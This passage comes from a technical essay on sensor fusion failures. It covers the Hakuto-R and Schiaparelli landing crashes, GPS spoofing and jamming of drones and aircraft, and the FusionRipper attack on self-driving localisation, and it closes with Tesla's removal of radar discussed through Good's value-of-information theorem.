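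When the lander passed its critical design review in February 2021, ispace planned to land in Lacus Somniorum, a basalt plain with few craters. It later switched to Atlas, Ujiie said, to get more out of the mission for itself and its customers. Mehta (2023) reports in *Moon Monday #129* that the company chose the new target only a month before the December 2022 launch. It had tested landings on the plain extensively, but a correct altitude reading there would never have jumped by 3 km. ispace acknowledged that its simulations had not adequately covered the terrain on the new route.

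The American engineering company Draper had written the landing software, but Ujiie accepted the blame for ispace because the fault originated in the requirements ispace had given Draper. Mynavi News' *ispaceには何が足りなかったのか?* (2026) argues that broader simulations should have revealed the problem, and that the lander might have succeeded on a flatter site. That seems plausible, because the guidance and control systems worked properly throughout. A gate's threshold is in effect an estimate of how far a working sensor's readings can differ from the prediction, so it needs to be re-estimated when the route changes.

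### How a rejected sensor stays rejected

ispace's announcement doesn't give the details of the rule. The software may have shut the rangefinder out for good after the first jump, as the A330's computers do with a unit that disagrees for more than a second. Or it may have tested every new reading and rejected each one. In practice the two can come to the same thing, because a gate can lock out a correct sensor permanently even if no rule tells it to.

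These numbers are illustrative and do not come from the mission. Suppose the software assigns its height estimate a standard deviation of 100 m and the rangefinder one of 10 m. It rejects any reading more than 3.29 standard deviations from the prediction, which is a gate at the 99.9% level. At the rim, the estimate becomes 3,000 m too low. The software also overestimates the rate of descent by 2 m/s, which adds 120 m to the error every minute.

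While the gate is rejecting readings, the software's stated uncertainty grows, at a rate that depends on the standard deviation s it assumes for its vertical speed. After t seconds:

gap between reading and estimate = 3,000 + 2t
largest gap the gate accepts = 3.29 × √(100² + 10² + (s·t)²)

| Time since the rim | Gap for a correct reading | Largest gap accepted if s = 0.5 m/s | Largest gap accepted if s = 2 m/s |
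|---|---|---|---|
| 0 min | 3,000 m | 330 m | 330 m |
| 5 min | 3,600 m | 590 m | 2,000 m |
| 10 min | 4,200 m | 1,040 m | 3,960 m |
| 15 min | 4,800 m | 1,520 m | 5,930 m |

If s is 0.5 m/s, the limit widens by at most about 1.6 m per second while the gap grows by 2 m per second, so each correct reading falls further outside the gate than the one before. If s is 2 m/s, which matches the real error, the gate accepts the rangefinder again after about 11 minutes.

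So one remedy is to let the stated uncertainty grow at least as fast as the real error. NASA's *Navigation Filter Design Best Practices* (2020) recommends a related precaution called underweighting. The filter gives a precise reading less weight than the standard formula would, so that the filter's stated variance doesn't shrink faster than its actual errors. This makes lockout less likely, but it wouldn't have covered a sudden error of 3 km. Waiting for the gate to widen is also risky. Eleven minutes is a long time near the end of a descent, and by then the gate in the example will accept any reading within 4.3 km of the estimate, including one from a broken sensor. FusionCore's loosened gate let in false satellite fixes in the same way.

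A quicker remedy is to readmit a sensor whose readings remain consistent with one another. Suppose a lander is descending at 50 m/s and its rangefinder reads 9,000 m just before the rim. One second later it reads 11,950 m, then 11,900 m and 11,850 m. After the initial jump, the readings fall at exactly the descent rate given by the inertial unit, which a broken rangefinder would be unlikely to reproduce. The software can run this test without knowing the true height, because subtracting one reading from the next cancels any constant offset. A fault that added a steady 3 km would also pass the test. But spoofed laser echoes are not a concern on the Moon, and for a lander approaching a crater, a cliff is a likelier explanation than such a fault.

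The software can also test its estimate by checking what should follow from it. A lander that has reached the ground stops moving. Hakuto-R kept sinking at about 1 m/s after its estimated height reached zero, so by that estimate it would have been some 60 m underground within a minute. A rule that treated this as proof of a wrong estimate and switched the rangefinder back on would not have needed anyone to choose the right threshold. But it might have acted too late, because the lander may not have had enough fuel left for the remaining 5 km.

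Controllers on Earth could also intervene if the spacecraft has the override switch that NASA recommends and can accept new filter settings in flight. Hakuto-R stayed in contact until it crashed, but controllers would have had to notice the discrepancy and work out which source was wrong before the lander ran out of fuel. A third onboard source of altitude data could resolve such a conflict faster, and reviewers recommended one after ispace's second crash.

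### Schiaparelli

Schiaparelli, a test of ESA's landing technology, reached Mars on 19 October 2016. Its software eventually used the altimeter's correct readings, but combined them with a false orientation and calculated a height below the ground. *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), the public version of the inquiry's findings, traces the error to the opening of the parachute.

The parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound, and the capsule swung beneath it more violently than the engineers' models had predicted. For a moment it rotated faster than its rotation sensor could measure, and the sensor correctly raised a flag to show that it had reached its limit. The engineers had expected this flag to last 15 milliseconds, but it stayed up much longer. During that time, the software calculated the capsule's orientation as if it were turning steadily at the sensor's maximum rate,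 when in fact it was swinging back and forth. The resulting estimate was wrong by about 165°, which is nearly upside down.

The error grew with the length of the flag. At 150° per second, a rate that simulations before the flight had already exceeded, a 15-millisecond flag would add about 2° of false rotation, while an error of 165° would take about 1.1 seconds to build up. The inquiry concluded that with a 15-millisecond flag the landing would probably have succeeded, and that the other weaknesses in the design would probably never have come to light.

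The error did no harm until the radar altimeter came on, nearly a minute after the parachute opened. The radar measured the distance to the ground along the capsule's axis, and the software converted this to height by multiplying it by the cosine of the angle between the axis and the vertical. The cosine is 1 when the capsule hangs straight down, but at a tilt of 165° it is −0.97, which would turn a distance of, for example, 4 km into a height of −3.9 km.

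The software compared the radar data with the inertial data, and the comparison failed for more than five seconds. It then used the radar data anyway, because the designers had reasoned that the lander could not land without the radar. The A330's rule for angle of attack similarly accepted a value unchecked after a fixed wait. Here, accepting the radar data was right, since the radar was working properly. But the designers had assumed that only the radar could cause a mismatch, and no rule made the software check the orientation.

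The radar data then entered the calculation at 14:46:46 UTC. Three seconds later the software released the parachute, because the calculated height was below the limit for release. The thrusters fired at 14:46:51 and stopped at 14:46:54. The software was set to stop them when the lander's total energy, calculated from its height and speed, fell below a threshold, and the large negative height put the total far below it. Schiaparelli was actually about 3.7 km up. It fell for 34 seconds and hit the ground at roughly 150 m/s.

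The inquiry noted that the software never checked whether the height was plausible, and it recommended several tests that would need no extra sensor:

- The height can't be negative.
- The height can't change from 3.7 km to a negative value in one second.
- The downward acceleration during the final descent can't exceed gravity.
- The height and acceleration should roughly follow the timeline calculated before the flight.
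- The estimated orientation has to make sense. If the capsule had really been upside down, its radar would have pointed at the sky and received no echo from the ground.

Any of the tests on height would have caught the error, but a test is only useful if the software has an alternative when the data fail it. The inquiry therefore also called for backup modes. It believed that Schiaparelli could still have landed by using the radar to work out which way was down. An even simpler fallback, treating the radar distance as the height, might have been enough for the descent under the parachute. The capsule was by then swinging by less than 3°, so the error would have been only about 0.1%.

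Shortages of money and time help explain why none of this was on board. The project had dropped its duplicate electronics partway through development for lack of funds, and the inquiry found that pressure to meet the launch date encouraged shortcuts in the handling of failures. The engineers had relied on Monte Carlo analysis, which simulates many landings under varying conditions, but their parachute model left out the pulsing of the canopy at supersonic speed. When NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory ran its own, more detailed model, the rotation exceeded the sensor's limit in a significant number of cases. ESA's simulations, like ispace's, could not reveal an event that the model did not contain. The inquiry recommended adding worst-case analysis, in which engineers combine the most unfavourable conditions.

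### ispace's second lander

ispace made its second attempt on 6 June 2025 with a lander named Resilience, and it failed again for want of a correct height. This time the software had no good readings to reject. ispace (2025) found that the laser rangefinder began to deliver valid measurements too late. The company ruled out the guidance software, the propulsion system and a wrongly mounted sensor, and concluded that the rangefinder had probably deteriorated in flight or had never performed as well as expected.

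Seradata's *Hakuto-R M2 'Resilience' crashes on Moon after laser rangefinder fault* reports that the first measurement came less than 900 m above the surface, with the lander descending at 66 m/s. Stopping within 900 m from that speed requires a steady deceleration of about 2.4 m/s². According to Payload's *ispace blames faulty hardware for failed lunar landing*, contact ended at a height of 193 m and a speed of 42 m/s. On these figures, the lander had decelerated at an average of only about 1.8 m/s² and would have needed about 4.6 m/s² to stop in the remaining distance.

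Company officials said that their software fixes from the first mission had worked, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Hardware Failure Doomed ispace's Mission 2* (2025). But the rangefinder gave no readings for most of the descent, so the flight can't have been a good test of how the software treats a correct reading that looks wrong.

Resilience carried two rangefinders, and its software could cope if one of them failed. According to ispace's *External Review Task Force Report* (2026), the software had no provision for both performing badly. The review panel, which included Christopher D'Souza, co-editor of NASA's handbook on navigation filters, called for protection against such common-cause failures. The panel also found that reviews of the landing software had identified poor rangefinder performance as a remaining risk, and that ispace's management knew of it but misjudged how likely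 it was.

The rangefinder was also a new model, because the maker had discontinued the one used on the first mission, according to Mehta in *Moon Monday #228*. ispace tested and simulated the new model as a black box, using only its published specifications. Mynavi News reports that the company never tested it at the real speed of descent. Resilience could have partly compensated with extra fuel, since it began its descent with about 4% more propellant than the landing plan allowed for. The panel recommended using such a surplus for a safer approach. A slower descent might have left enough room to brake once the readings arrived.

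The panel's first recommendation was to add terrain-relative navigation, in which software finds the lander's position by matching camera images of the ground to a map. Future landers could then determine their height without a laser or a running sum of accelerations. But the panel said the method must not rely on an existing estimate or measurement of altitude. If the software needed the lander's height to interpret the images, an error in that height could carry over into the result, which would then seem to confirm the wrong height. ispace plans to build on the system that the Japanese space agency used for its SLIM lander, which reached the Moon in 2024. Its next lander, ULTRA, has passed its preliminary design review and is due to launch in 2028, according to sorae's *ispace、月着陸船「ULTRA」の基本設計審査を完了 エンジン変更を反映し次の開発段階へ* (2026).

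## Drones and aircraft given false satellite positions

False satellite positions are usually the result of deliberate deception, unlike the ice, terrain and faulty electronics that misled the airliners' flight computers and the lunar landing software. Armies broadcast false signals to throw enemy drones off course, and every other receiver in range picks them up too. In 2026, Ukrainian long-range drones on their way to Russian ports repeatedly ended up in Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Finland. Officials and outside experts mostly blame Russian jamming and spoofing, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the drones came from Ukraine.

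### Ukrainian drones in the Baltic states and Finland

Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026) describes three crashes within about 48 hours in late March. One drone flew over Belarus and crashed in southeastern Lithuania. Another entered Latvia from Russia and exploded about ten minutes after Latvian radar detected it. The third struck the chimney of the Auvere power station in Estonia at 3:43 a.m. on 25 March, without hurting anyone or reducing the plant's output. A few days later a drone crashed in Finland with an unexploded warhead, according to Ta Nea's *Συναγερμός σε Εσθονία και Λετονία* (2026).

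The incidents continued for months. In May, a drone crashed near an oil storage site in the Latvian city of Rēzekne, and the dispute that followed brought down the prime minister (Kyiv Independent, *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies*). On 19 May, a Romanian F-16 shot down another drone over Estonia. At least four more strayed into Baltic airspace in one night in November (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*). Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem, counted 39 incursions on 12 days and six drones that fell on Estonian territory (Daily Baltic, 2026, *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times*).

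Several of these drones are known to be Ukrainian. Estonia's security service identified the Auvere drone as Ukrainian, and Ukraine apologised to Finland and Latvia. How plausible the explanations for their arrival are depends partly on how such drones navigate.

### Two sources with opposite weaknesses

Dominykas Petrulaitis, an aeronautics specialist at Vilnius Tech, told the Lithuanian news site Lrytas that Ukraine's long-range drones follow a route planned before launch. They navigate mainly by satellite, with inertial navigation as the backup. Satellite fixes don't become less accurate as the flight goes on, but the signals are faint and a transmitter on the ground can easily drown them out. An inertial unit needs no outside signal, so radio interference can't falsify its readings, but its position estimate drifts. The autopilot therefore uses a Kalman filter, which predicts the drone's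 position from the inertial readings and corrects the prediction with a satellite fix every few seconds.

A constant error b in the measured acceleration makes the position drift by about ½bt² after t seconds. Petrulaitis gives a drift of about 50 m in 17 minutes for good miniature sensors. By this formula, b would have to be about 0.0001 m/s², a hundred-thousandth of gravity. Cheap accelerometers can be off by a hundred times as much, which gives about 5 km in the same time. Errors in orientation add to this. If the software has the drone's tilt wrong by 0.1°, it counts about 0.017 m/s² of gravity as sideways acceleration.

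A drone can also estimate its position from its airspeed and compass heading, but an unmeasured wind of 5 m/s carries it 18 km off course every hour. Some of Ukraine's targets are up to 1,000 km from its territory, which is a five-hour flight at 200 km/h.

Jamming forces the drone onto this drifting backup and also makes spoofing easier. A receiver tracking a satellite looks for the next part of its signal within narrow limits of time and frequency, so a crude imitation has little effect. Once noise breaks the receiver's lock, it searches much more widely. A strong false signal can then capture it, according to the Romanian news agency Mediafax, summarising a report in The Telegraph. Ramsey Faragher, head of the Royal Institute of Navigation, says the public signals are unencrypted, so software that imitates them perfectly is easy to write.

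The filter's gate is also widest after a period of jamming. With a cheap accelerometer whose error is 0.01 m/s², the position estimate drifts about 1.8 km in ten minutes. If the filter correctly sets the standard deviation of its position to 1.8 km, a 95% gate will accept any fix within about 3.5 km of the predicted position.

According to Mediafax, the false signals place Ukrainian drones deeper inside Russia than they are, so the drones turn west. If the false position is 40 km too far east, the drone ends up 40 km west of where it was meant to go. The Auvere power station is less than 50 km from Ust-Luga, the port Ukraine was attacking that night, so an error of this size could explain the crash.

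### Accident or deliberate diversion

Jamming without spoofing could have had the same result, because a drone can stray across a border when its backup navigation system drifts. Investigators may not be able to tell the two apart from wreckage alone. They would need a surviving record of what the receiver reported during the flight.

Besides interference, Herem lists mistakes in programming the routes, technical faults, and physical damage from Russian air defences as possible causes. He has no confirmed explanation for a drone that entered Estonia on 11 November after crossing Lithuania and Latvia. Military Times points out that small navigation errors grow over such long flights. Interference is still a plausible explanation for many of the cases, because Russian transmitters are known to jam and falsify satellite signals in the region and the drones strayed during attacks on ports that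 Russia was defending.

Whether Russia sends drones into NATO countries on purpose is more doubtful. Ukraine's foreign ministry says it does, and so does Lithuania's foreign minister, Kęstutis Budrys, according to Antena 3's *Drona ucraineană doborâtă de un pilot român arată o nouă problemă*. In March, Western officials described the incidents as accidents. The figures are at least as consistent with a side effect of Russian interference with satellite signals as with a deliberate plan. Forsal's *Ukraińskie drony spadły na kraje NATO. Sąsiad Rosji traci cierpliwość*, citing the Finnish armed forces, reports that Ukraine sent about 2,500 drones against targets around the eastern Gulf of Finland in one week of March. Estonia's 39 incursions over eight months would be less than 2% of that week's total, and most of the drones that entered Estonia left within minutes. More would probably have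 arrived if Russian operators could steer drones across the border at will, though this doesn't rule out that they diverted a few on purpose.

### Checking a satellite position

A receiver calculates its position from the time that each satellite's signal takes to arrive. It has four unknowns, namely three coordinates and the error of its own clock, so it needs at least four satellites. Any further satellite provides a check, which engineers call receiver autonomous integrity monitoring. The receiver finds the position that best fits all n signals and works out the remaining mismatch r for each one. If σ is the normal noise in a signal, it then calculates

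T = (r₁/σ)² + (r₂/σ)² + … + (rₙ/σ)²

and raises an alarm if T is too large. The threshold comes from the same table as a Kalman filter's gate, with n − 4 in place of the number of components. With five satellites, chance alone would push T above 10.83 once in a thousand times. As with duplicate sensors, the number of spares matters. Five satellites can reveal that one signal is wrong, and six can usually show which.

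Engineers designed this check to detect a single faulty satellite. An attacker who imitates all the satellites can make the signals consistent with one false position, which keeps T small. This is a common-cause failure, like the one on the XL Airways A320, where the computers rejected a working vane because two frozen ones agreed. The check can still help if the receiver picks up a mixture of real and false signals.

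The direction a signal comes from is harder to fake. Real signals arrive from satellites spread across the sky, while a ground transmitter's signals all come from one place near the horizon. An antenna with several elements can detect this difference and block reception from the transmitter's direction. Petrulaitis says that Russia's Geran attack drones carry such antennas, with 4 or 16 elements, and that the larger type can block about 15 ground transmitters at once. Ukraine's drones generally lack them because Ukraine relies on large numbers of cheap drones and accepts that some will go astray.

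Satellites can also prevent imitation through authentication, adding a code that only their operator can produce and that receivers can verify. Europe's Galileo system has begun to do this on its public signal. An attacker can still jam the signal, just as an attacker could withhold the unforgeable messages that Pease, Shostak and Lamport studied. An attacker can also record a genuine signal and rebroadcast it late, and a delay of one microsecond adds 300 m to the measured distance.

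Much simpler tests should catch some false signals. Faragher says Russia also broadcasts dates that are wrong by years or decades, which can crash a drone's software or make it restart. A plausibility check like those the Schiaparelli inquiry recommended would reject such a date. Checks on signal strength and frequency are also simple, but *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) rates them ineffective against stealthy attacks.

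A navigation source that doesn't use satellite signals can reveal spoofing that the receiver can't detect. The inertial unit is the obvious candidate, but its drift limits how strict the comparison can be. If cheap sensors may drift by 5 km in 17 minutes, the software can't treat a 3 km disagreement after that time as proof of spoofing. Matching camera images or altimeter readings to a stored map avoids this drift. According to Mediafax, drones that navigate by camera and terrain can attack targets almost 500 km away. But open sea has no features to match, cloud and snow can hide landmarks, and the equipment adds to the cost of a single-use drone.

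### A jump is caught and a drift gets through

At a Norwegian exercise in 2024, engineers strengthened a false signal over about 40 minutes, and the test site's reported position moved into the Norwegian Sea. TechSpot's *Norway spent 40 minutes convincing a helicopter's GPS it was flying into* (2026) contrasts this with jamming, which operators can notice quickly because the data stop. During a slow deception, the system keeps working with data that look valid.

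A Kalman filter with a gate is vulnerable to this because it compares each reading with its own latest estimate. The vehicle in the earlier example has a prediction variance of 4 and a sensor variance of 1, so the gain is 0.8 and the 95% gate lies 4.4 m from the prediction. These values stay constant if enough uncertainty builds up between readings. If a false reading places the vehicle 103 m from its true position, the squared innovation is more than 2,000 times its expected variance, and the gate discards the reading. If each false reading lies only 4 m beyond the prediction, the gate accepts it and the filter moves its estimate 3.2 m further in the false direction each time.

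| False reading | Its distance from the true position | Innovation | Error of the estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.0 m | 4 m | 3.2 m |
| 2nd | 7.2 m | 4 m | 6.4 m |
| 3rd | 10.4 m | 4 m | 9.6 m |
| 32nd | 103.2 m | 4 m | 102.4 m |

Every reading passes the gate, and each one moves the estimate another 3.2 m. The 32nd reading is as far from the true position as the one the gate would have discarded at the start. At one reading per second, the shift takes about half a minute.

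A sequence monitor, which tests a series of innovations together, would detect this drift within about four readings. But a slower drift moves the position estimate further before the monitor detects it. If the innovations average d metres, the average of n of them exceeds the 99.9% limit once n reaches about 54/d², by which time the estimate has moved about 43/d metres. The estimate therefore moves 87 m in 217 readings if d is 0.5 m, and more than 430 m in an hour and a half if d is 0.1 m.

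### Detecting spoofing from a drone's movements

Researchers at East Texas A&M University tested whether a drone's movements could reveal that its reported position was wrong. Harrison (2026) explains in *Researchers test AI to detect GPS spoofing in drones* that the researchers' models use the drone's speed, direction and travel time, much as a navigator tracks a ship from its speed and heading. The models use no data from the satellite receiver.

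The team used a public dataset of 96 real flights, 42 normal and 54 under controlled spoofing. In some attacks the drone received a single false location, and in others the false coordinates changed over time. The researchers tested on 22 whole flights that they had kept out of training. Neighbouring stretches of one flight resemble each other, so a model trained on part of a flight would have an unfair advantage on the rest.

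The team compared eight models. The best had already learned general patterns from large collections of data recorded over time, and the team trained only an added part that sorts short stretches of flight into normal and abnormal. One of these, Chronos, used only ten consecutive readings and scored 97.5% on a measure that combines the share of abnormal stretches the model detects with the share of its alerts that are correct.

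This is a strong result for so little data, but it would still produce many false alarms in use. If both shares were 97.5% and half of the test stretches were abnormal, the model would flag 2.5% of normal stretches, or one every 40 seconds at one check per second. Waiting for several alerts in a row would reduce the false alarms but slow the response. The dataset was also public, so the attacks in it weren't designed to evade these particular models. The researchers have analysed only recorded flights so far and plan to run the checks in flight next.

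### A self-driving car that rejected its laser scanner

In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) studied how a false satellite position can affect a vehicle that also has a good independent source of position data. They tested the localisation software of Baidu's Apollo self-driving system, which fused satellite positions, inertial data and lidar scans matched to a stored map. The whole system had a reported accuracy of about 5 cm. Engineers generally thought such fusion would defeat spoofing, since no single input could determine the result.

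Shen and colleagues first looked for the largest error that spoofing could cause at different moments in a recorded drive. In 71% of the results, the car's estimated position moved less than 50 cm to the side. A car would have to be more than 90 cm off to leave the road and 2.4 m off to enter the opposite lane. But a few results exceeded 2 m, and in all of those the error grew exponentially. In what the researchers call a take-over effect, the false satellite position became the dominant input, and the filter eventually rejected the others, including the correct lidar position.

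It occurred when the filter's position estimate was relatively uncertain because of sensor noise and inaccuracies in the algorithms. Greater uncertainty raises the gain. With a sensor variance of 1, the gain is 0.2 for a prediction variance of 0.25 and 0.8 for a prediction variance of 4, so the same false reading moves the less certain estimate four times as far. Once the estimate has moved far enough, the correct lidar position lies outside the gate. Hakuto-R's software discarded correct rangefinder readings in the same way, though nobody had caused that disagreement deliberately.

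The team built an attack, FusionRipper, to exploit these moments and ran it on six recordings of real drives. With the most effective settings for each recording and up to two minutes per attempt, it pushed the position error past the off-road limit in at least 97% of attempts and past the wrong-way limit in at least 91.3%. Successful attempts took under 35 seconds on average. When the researchers chose the settings in advance, the average success rates fell to 84.2% for the off-road limit and 80.7% for the wrong-way limit.

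These figures come from attacks on recorded sensor data. The attacker is assumed to follow the car, track its position precisely and fully control what its satellite receiver reports, and each of these requirements would make an attack on a real road harder. The experiment still showed that fusion is not a defence in itself. The car's cameras couldn't have helped as the system was designed, because the perception software looked only for obstacles and left the localisation software to keep the car on the road.

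Shen and colleagues suggested using lane detection as a check. Lane markings show where the car is relative to the road without satellites or a stored position, and a camera should be able to detect a 90 cm error as long as it can see the markings. Shen (2021) reported that the team had told 29 companies about the weakness, and that 17 of them had begun to investigate and one was working on a fix. *GNSS Spoofing Detection Based on Opportunistic Position Information* (2025) compares the satellite position with any other available position sources, and *High-Order Liquid Evidence Modeling for Continuous and Subtle GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2026) addresses slow, continuous attacks on self-driving cars.

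### When distrust is enough for the attacker

A country defending a port only needs a drone to miss its target and doesn't have to steer it anywhere in particular. If the drone's software detects the interference and stops using satellite navigation, it has made the right decision, but the drone still drifts off target because detecting a false position doesn't provide the true one.

The rule for trusting the receiver again therefore matters. If the software banned the receiver for the rest of the flight, as the A330 does with a rejected air data unit, a few minutes of crude spoofing would deny it satellite positioning for as long as hours of jamming would. An attacker might even prefer a false signal that is easy to detect. But if the software trusts the receiver again too readily, it may accept the next false signal.

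Hakuto-R's software could reasonably have started using its rangefinder again once the readings changed at the rate the inertial unit predicted. That test isn't enough for a drone's satellite positions, because a spoofer can pass it by copying the drone's motion and adding a constant offset. Before the drone can safely use the satellites again, its software needs a second source of absolute position, such as a landmark recognised by a camera.

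Attackers can also exploit a machine's safety rules. Some spoofers broadcast signals that make a drone's position appear to be at an airport, probably because many consumer drones are programmed not to fly near airports and will land.

### False warnings in airliners

Airliners receive the same signals. Obozrevatel's *Цифровая ловушка*, which also draws on The Telegraph, says that most spoofing of passenger aircraft is a by-product of military defence against drones. It reports 27 affected flights on 1 August 2023, 1,394 on the same date in 2024, 806 in 2025 and 1,444 in 2026. Single days are a poor guide to year-to-year trends, but the rise since 2023 is too large to be explained by the choice of date. The training company FlightSafety cites US Federal Aviation Administration figures averaging 900 spoofing reports a day worldwide in June 2025.

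Most flights cope well because airliners carry much better inertial units than cheap drones and can also use ground radio beacons. A receiver over Poland once reported that the aircraft was in Lima, an error that any comparison with the inertial position would expose. When about fifty aircraft over the Netherlands had GPS trouble for about twenty minutes in November 2026, seven on their way to Schiphol reported problems and landed safely using other systems, according to IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026). Dutch air traffic control thinks jamming was the likely cause.

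The terrain warning system is more vulnerable to false positions. It compares the aircraft's satellite position with a stored map of the ground and warns the crew to pull up if a mountain lies ahead. A false position can trigger this warning over flat country, and pilots have reported such warnings at cruising altitude. The system can also fail to warn of a real mountain if the false position is over a plain.

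Crews who hear many false warnings learn to disregard them. If one warning in a thousand is genuine, a pilot who ignores them all will be right 999 times but may hit a mountain when the warning is real. A needless climb uses some fuel and could bring the aircraft closer to traffic above, so obeying is still the better policy at those odds, but it is hard to keep doing so after dozens of false alarms. An attacker with no interest in airliners can therefore lead their crews to ignore a warning system that still works.

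A crew cruising at 35,000 ft can safely dismiss a terrain warning because no mountain on Earth reaches 30,000 ft, and software could do this for them using air pressure alone. That check doesn't help during an approach among mountains, where the warning matters most. A radio altimeter measures the height above the ground directly below without satellites, but it gives little notice of a steep slope ahead. *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (2025) points out that most research has concerned technical detection, and instead reports observations of student pilots during three simulated attacks.

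### The crash in New Mexico

Shortly after midnight on 14 May 2026, a twin-engine air ambulance hit a mountain near Ruidoso, New Mexico, killing both pilots and the two flight nurses. Investigators are examining the role of GPS jamming in the crash. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* confirms that the military was jamming GPS in the area and that the pilots told air traffic control they had lost GPS. Three other aircraft reported the same problem. An official notice had warned pilots of the jamming.

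The controller gave the crew headings to fly and had someone ask the military to stop. The crew requested an approach that uses radio beams from the ground instead of GPS. At 00:08 they reported seeing Ruidoso and accepted clearance for a visual approach, which made them responsible for avoiding the terrain. About two minutes later, air traffic control told the military it could resume. The aircraft struck the mountain at about 00:15, at an elevation of roughly 9,950 ft, on a clear but moonless night.

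The NTSB has not named a cause, and its preliminary report doesn't mention whether a terrain warning sounded. Retired airline pilot John Cox, quoted in ABC News' *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* (2026), said that losing GPS should not by itself cause a crash. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026) goes beyond the evidence in stating that the NTSB has found jamming to be a factor.

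Todd Humphreys, who has taken part in GPS tests at the nearby White Sands Missile Range, says that some of them involve spoofing, and that the Army placed powerful jammers around the edge of the range to keep the false signals from misleading civilian aircraft. The Army in effect decided that pilots are safer with no satellite position than with a false one. That is usually true, since a crew that knows GPS is gone can turn to other instruments, but losing GPS leaves them with fewer ways to detect a mountain in the dark. The NTSB expects to publish its final report in 2027.

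## Tesla's removal of radar and the detection of blinded cameras

A designer can avoid conflicts between different kinds of sensor by fitting only one kind. Tesla did this with Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. Tesla's cars used to carry a forward-facing radar as well as cameras, but in mid-2021 the company began removing it from new cars. Its engineers reportedly tried to persuade Elon Musk, the chief executive, to keep the radar, according to Electrek's *Elon Musk is lying about Tesla's self-driving* (2025).

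A car with only cameras has no other kind of sensor to check them against, though Musk maintains that adding other kinds makes a car less safe. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating whether Tesla's software detects when glare, fog or dust has blinded the cameras.

### The sensor-contention argument

In August 2025 Musk wrote on X that lidar and radar "reduce safety due to sensor contention". His argument has three premises:

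- Radar and lidar sometimes disagree with cameras.
- When they do, the software has to pick a winner.
- This ambiguity increases risk.

Musk concluded that Tesla had made its cars safer by turning their radars off. He also claimed that disagreement between sensors was why driverless taxis from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, couldn't use highways. But Electrek points out that Waymo had been running driverless tests with employees on freeways in three cities for years.

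Radar and lidar data sometimes conflict with camera data because the sensors measure different things. Radar measures distance and relative speed directly from its echoes, but it shows shapes poorly and can pick up a strong echo from a metal sign that the car will pass under. A camera shows shapes, colours and lane markings, but software has to work out the distances.

Much of sensor fusion takes a weighted average of the sensors' measurements, so the claim that one sensor must win is wrong in those cases. Suppose the cameras measure an object's sideways position with a standard deviation of 0.2 m and the radar measures it with a standard deviation of 0.6 m. The best weights are 90% for the cameras and 10% for the radar, and the combined estimate has a standard deviation of 0.19 m, slightly better than the cameras alone.

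In May 2021 Musk had made a narrower claim in private messages to Fred Lambert, Electrek's editor. He wrote that vision had become so good that radar "actually reduces signal/noise". In the example, adding radar makes the estimate worse only if the software uses the wrong weights. If it takes a plain average, as though the two sensors were equally precise, the standard deviation rises to 0.32 m, which is worse than the cameras alone. Musk also told Lambert that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but said that no such radar existed. Lambert pointed him to existing ones and got no reply. Musk was then objecting to poor radar, whereas his 2025 posts condemn lidar and radar in general.

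Averaging sensor readings makes less sense for deciding whether an object is present, since a stopped truck is either there or not. Software can still combine the readings into a probability that the object is there, and compare the consequences of braking with those of driving on. Some designs instead choose one reading over another. The gate in Baidu's localisation software, for example, rejected a correct lidar position in favour of a false satellite one.

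### What free information is worth

Musk's third premise conflicts with a well-known result in decision theory. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a decision-maker who maximises expected utility (the probability-weighted average value of the outcomes) never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence first. Leonard Savage had shown the same in 1954. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) finds earlier versions in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

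The proof is short, and *Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial* (2017) sets out a version of it. Let U(a) be the utility of action a, and let e be a reading that the decision-maker may get. The expected utilities without and with the reading are

without = max over a of E[U(a)]
with = Σ P(e) × max over a of E[U(a) | e]

Without the reading, the best action is some a₀. After any reading, a₀ is still available, so the best action then has an expected utility at least as high as that of a₀. This also holds on average over all possible readings, and the average for a₀ is its original expected utility. The reading has positive value if there is some chance that it will make another action better than a₀, and zero value otherwise.

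Good assumed that the decision-maker learns something for certain. Sensor readings rarely justify certainty, but *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends Good's result to uncertain evidence.

For example, suppose the cameras show a clear road and the probability that they have missed a stopped vehicle is 1 in 2,000. Braking does 1 unit of harm, and hitting the vehicle does 500. Without radar the car should drive on, because the average harm is only 500/2,000 = 0.25 units. Suppose the car also has a radar that detects 90% of stopped vehicles and raises a false alarm on 1% of clear roads. An alarm raises the probability of a stopped vehicle to about 4.3%, and the average harm of driving on to about 22 units. The car should then brake, even though the cameras are still almost certainly right, and it doesn't need to decide which sensor to believe.

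| Radar's false alarm rate | What the software assumes | Response to a radar alarm | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No radar | – | – | 0.25 |
| 1% | 1% | Brake | 0.035 |
| 30% | 30% | Ignore it | 0.25 |
| 30% | 1% | Brake | 0.33 |

If the software has a correct model of the radar's noise, even a terrible radar leaves the car no worse off, because the software ignores it. In this example, the alarms stop being worth acting on when the false alarm rate reaches about 22%. But if the software assumes a rate of 1% when the true rate is 30%, the car does worse than it would with no radar.

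### How an extra sensor can do harm

The last row of the table is consistent with Good's theorem, which guarantees only that extra data won't worsen the expected outcome as calculated from the software's own probabilities. If those probabilities are wrong, the extra data can increase needless braking even when the calculation predicts an improvement.

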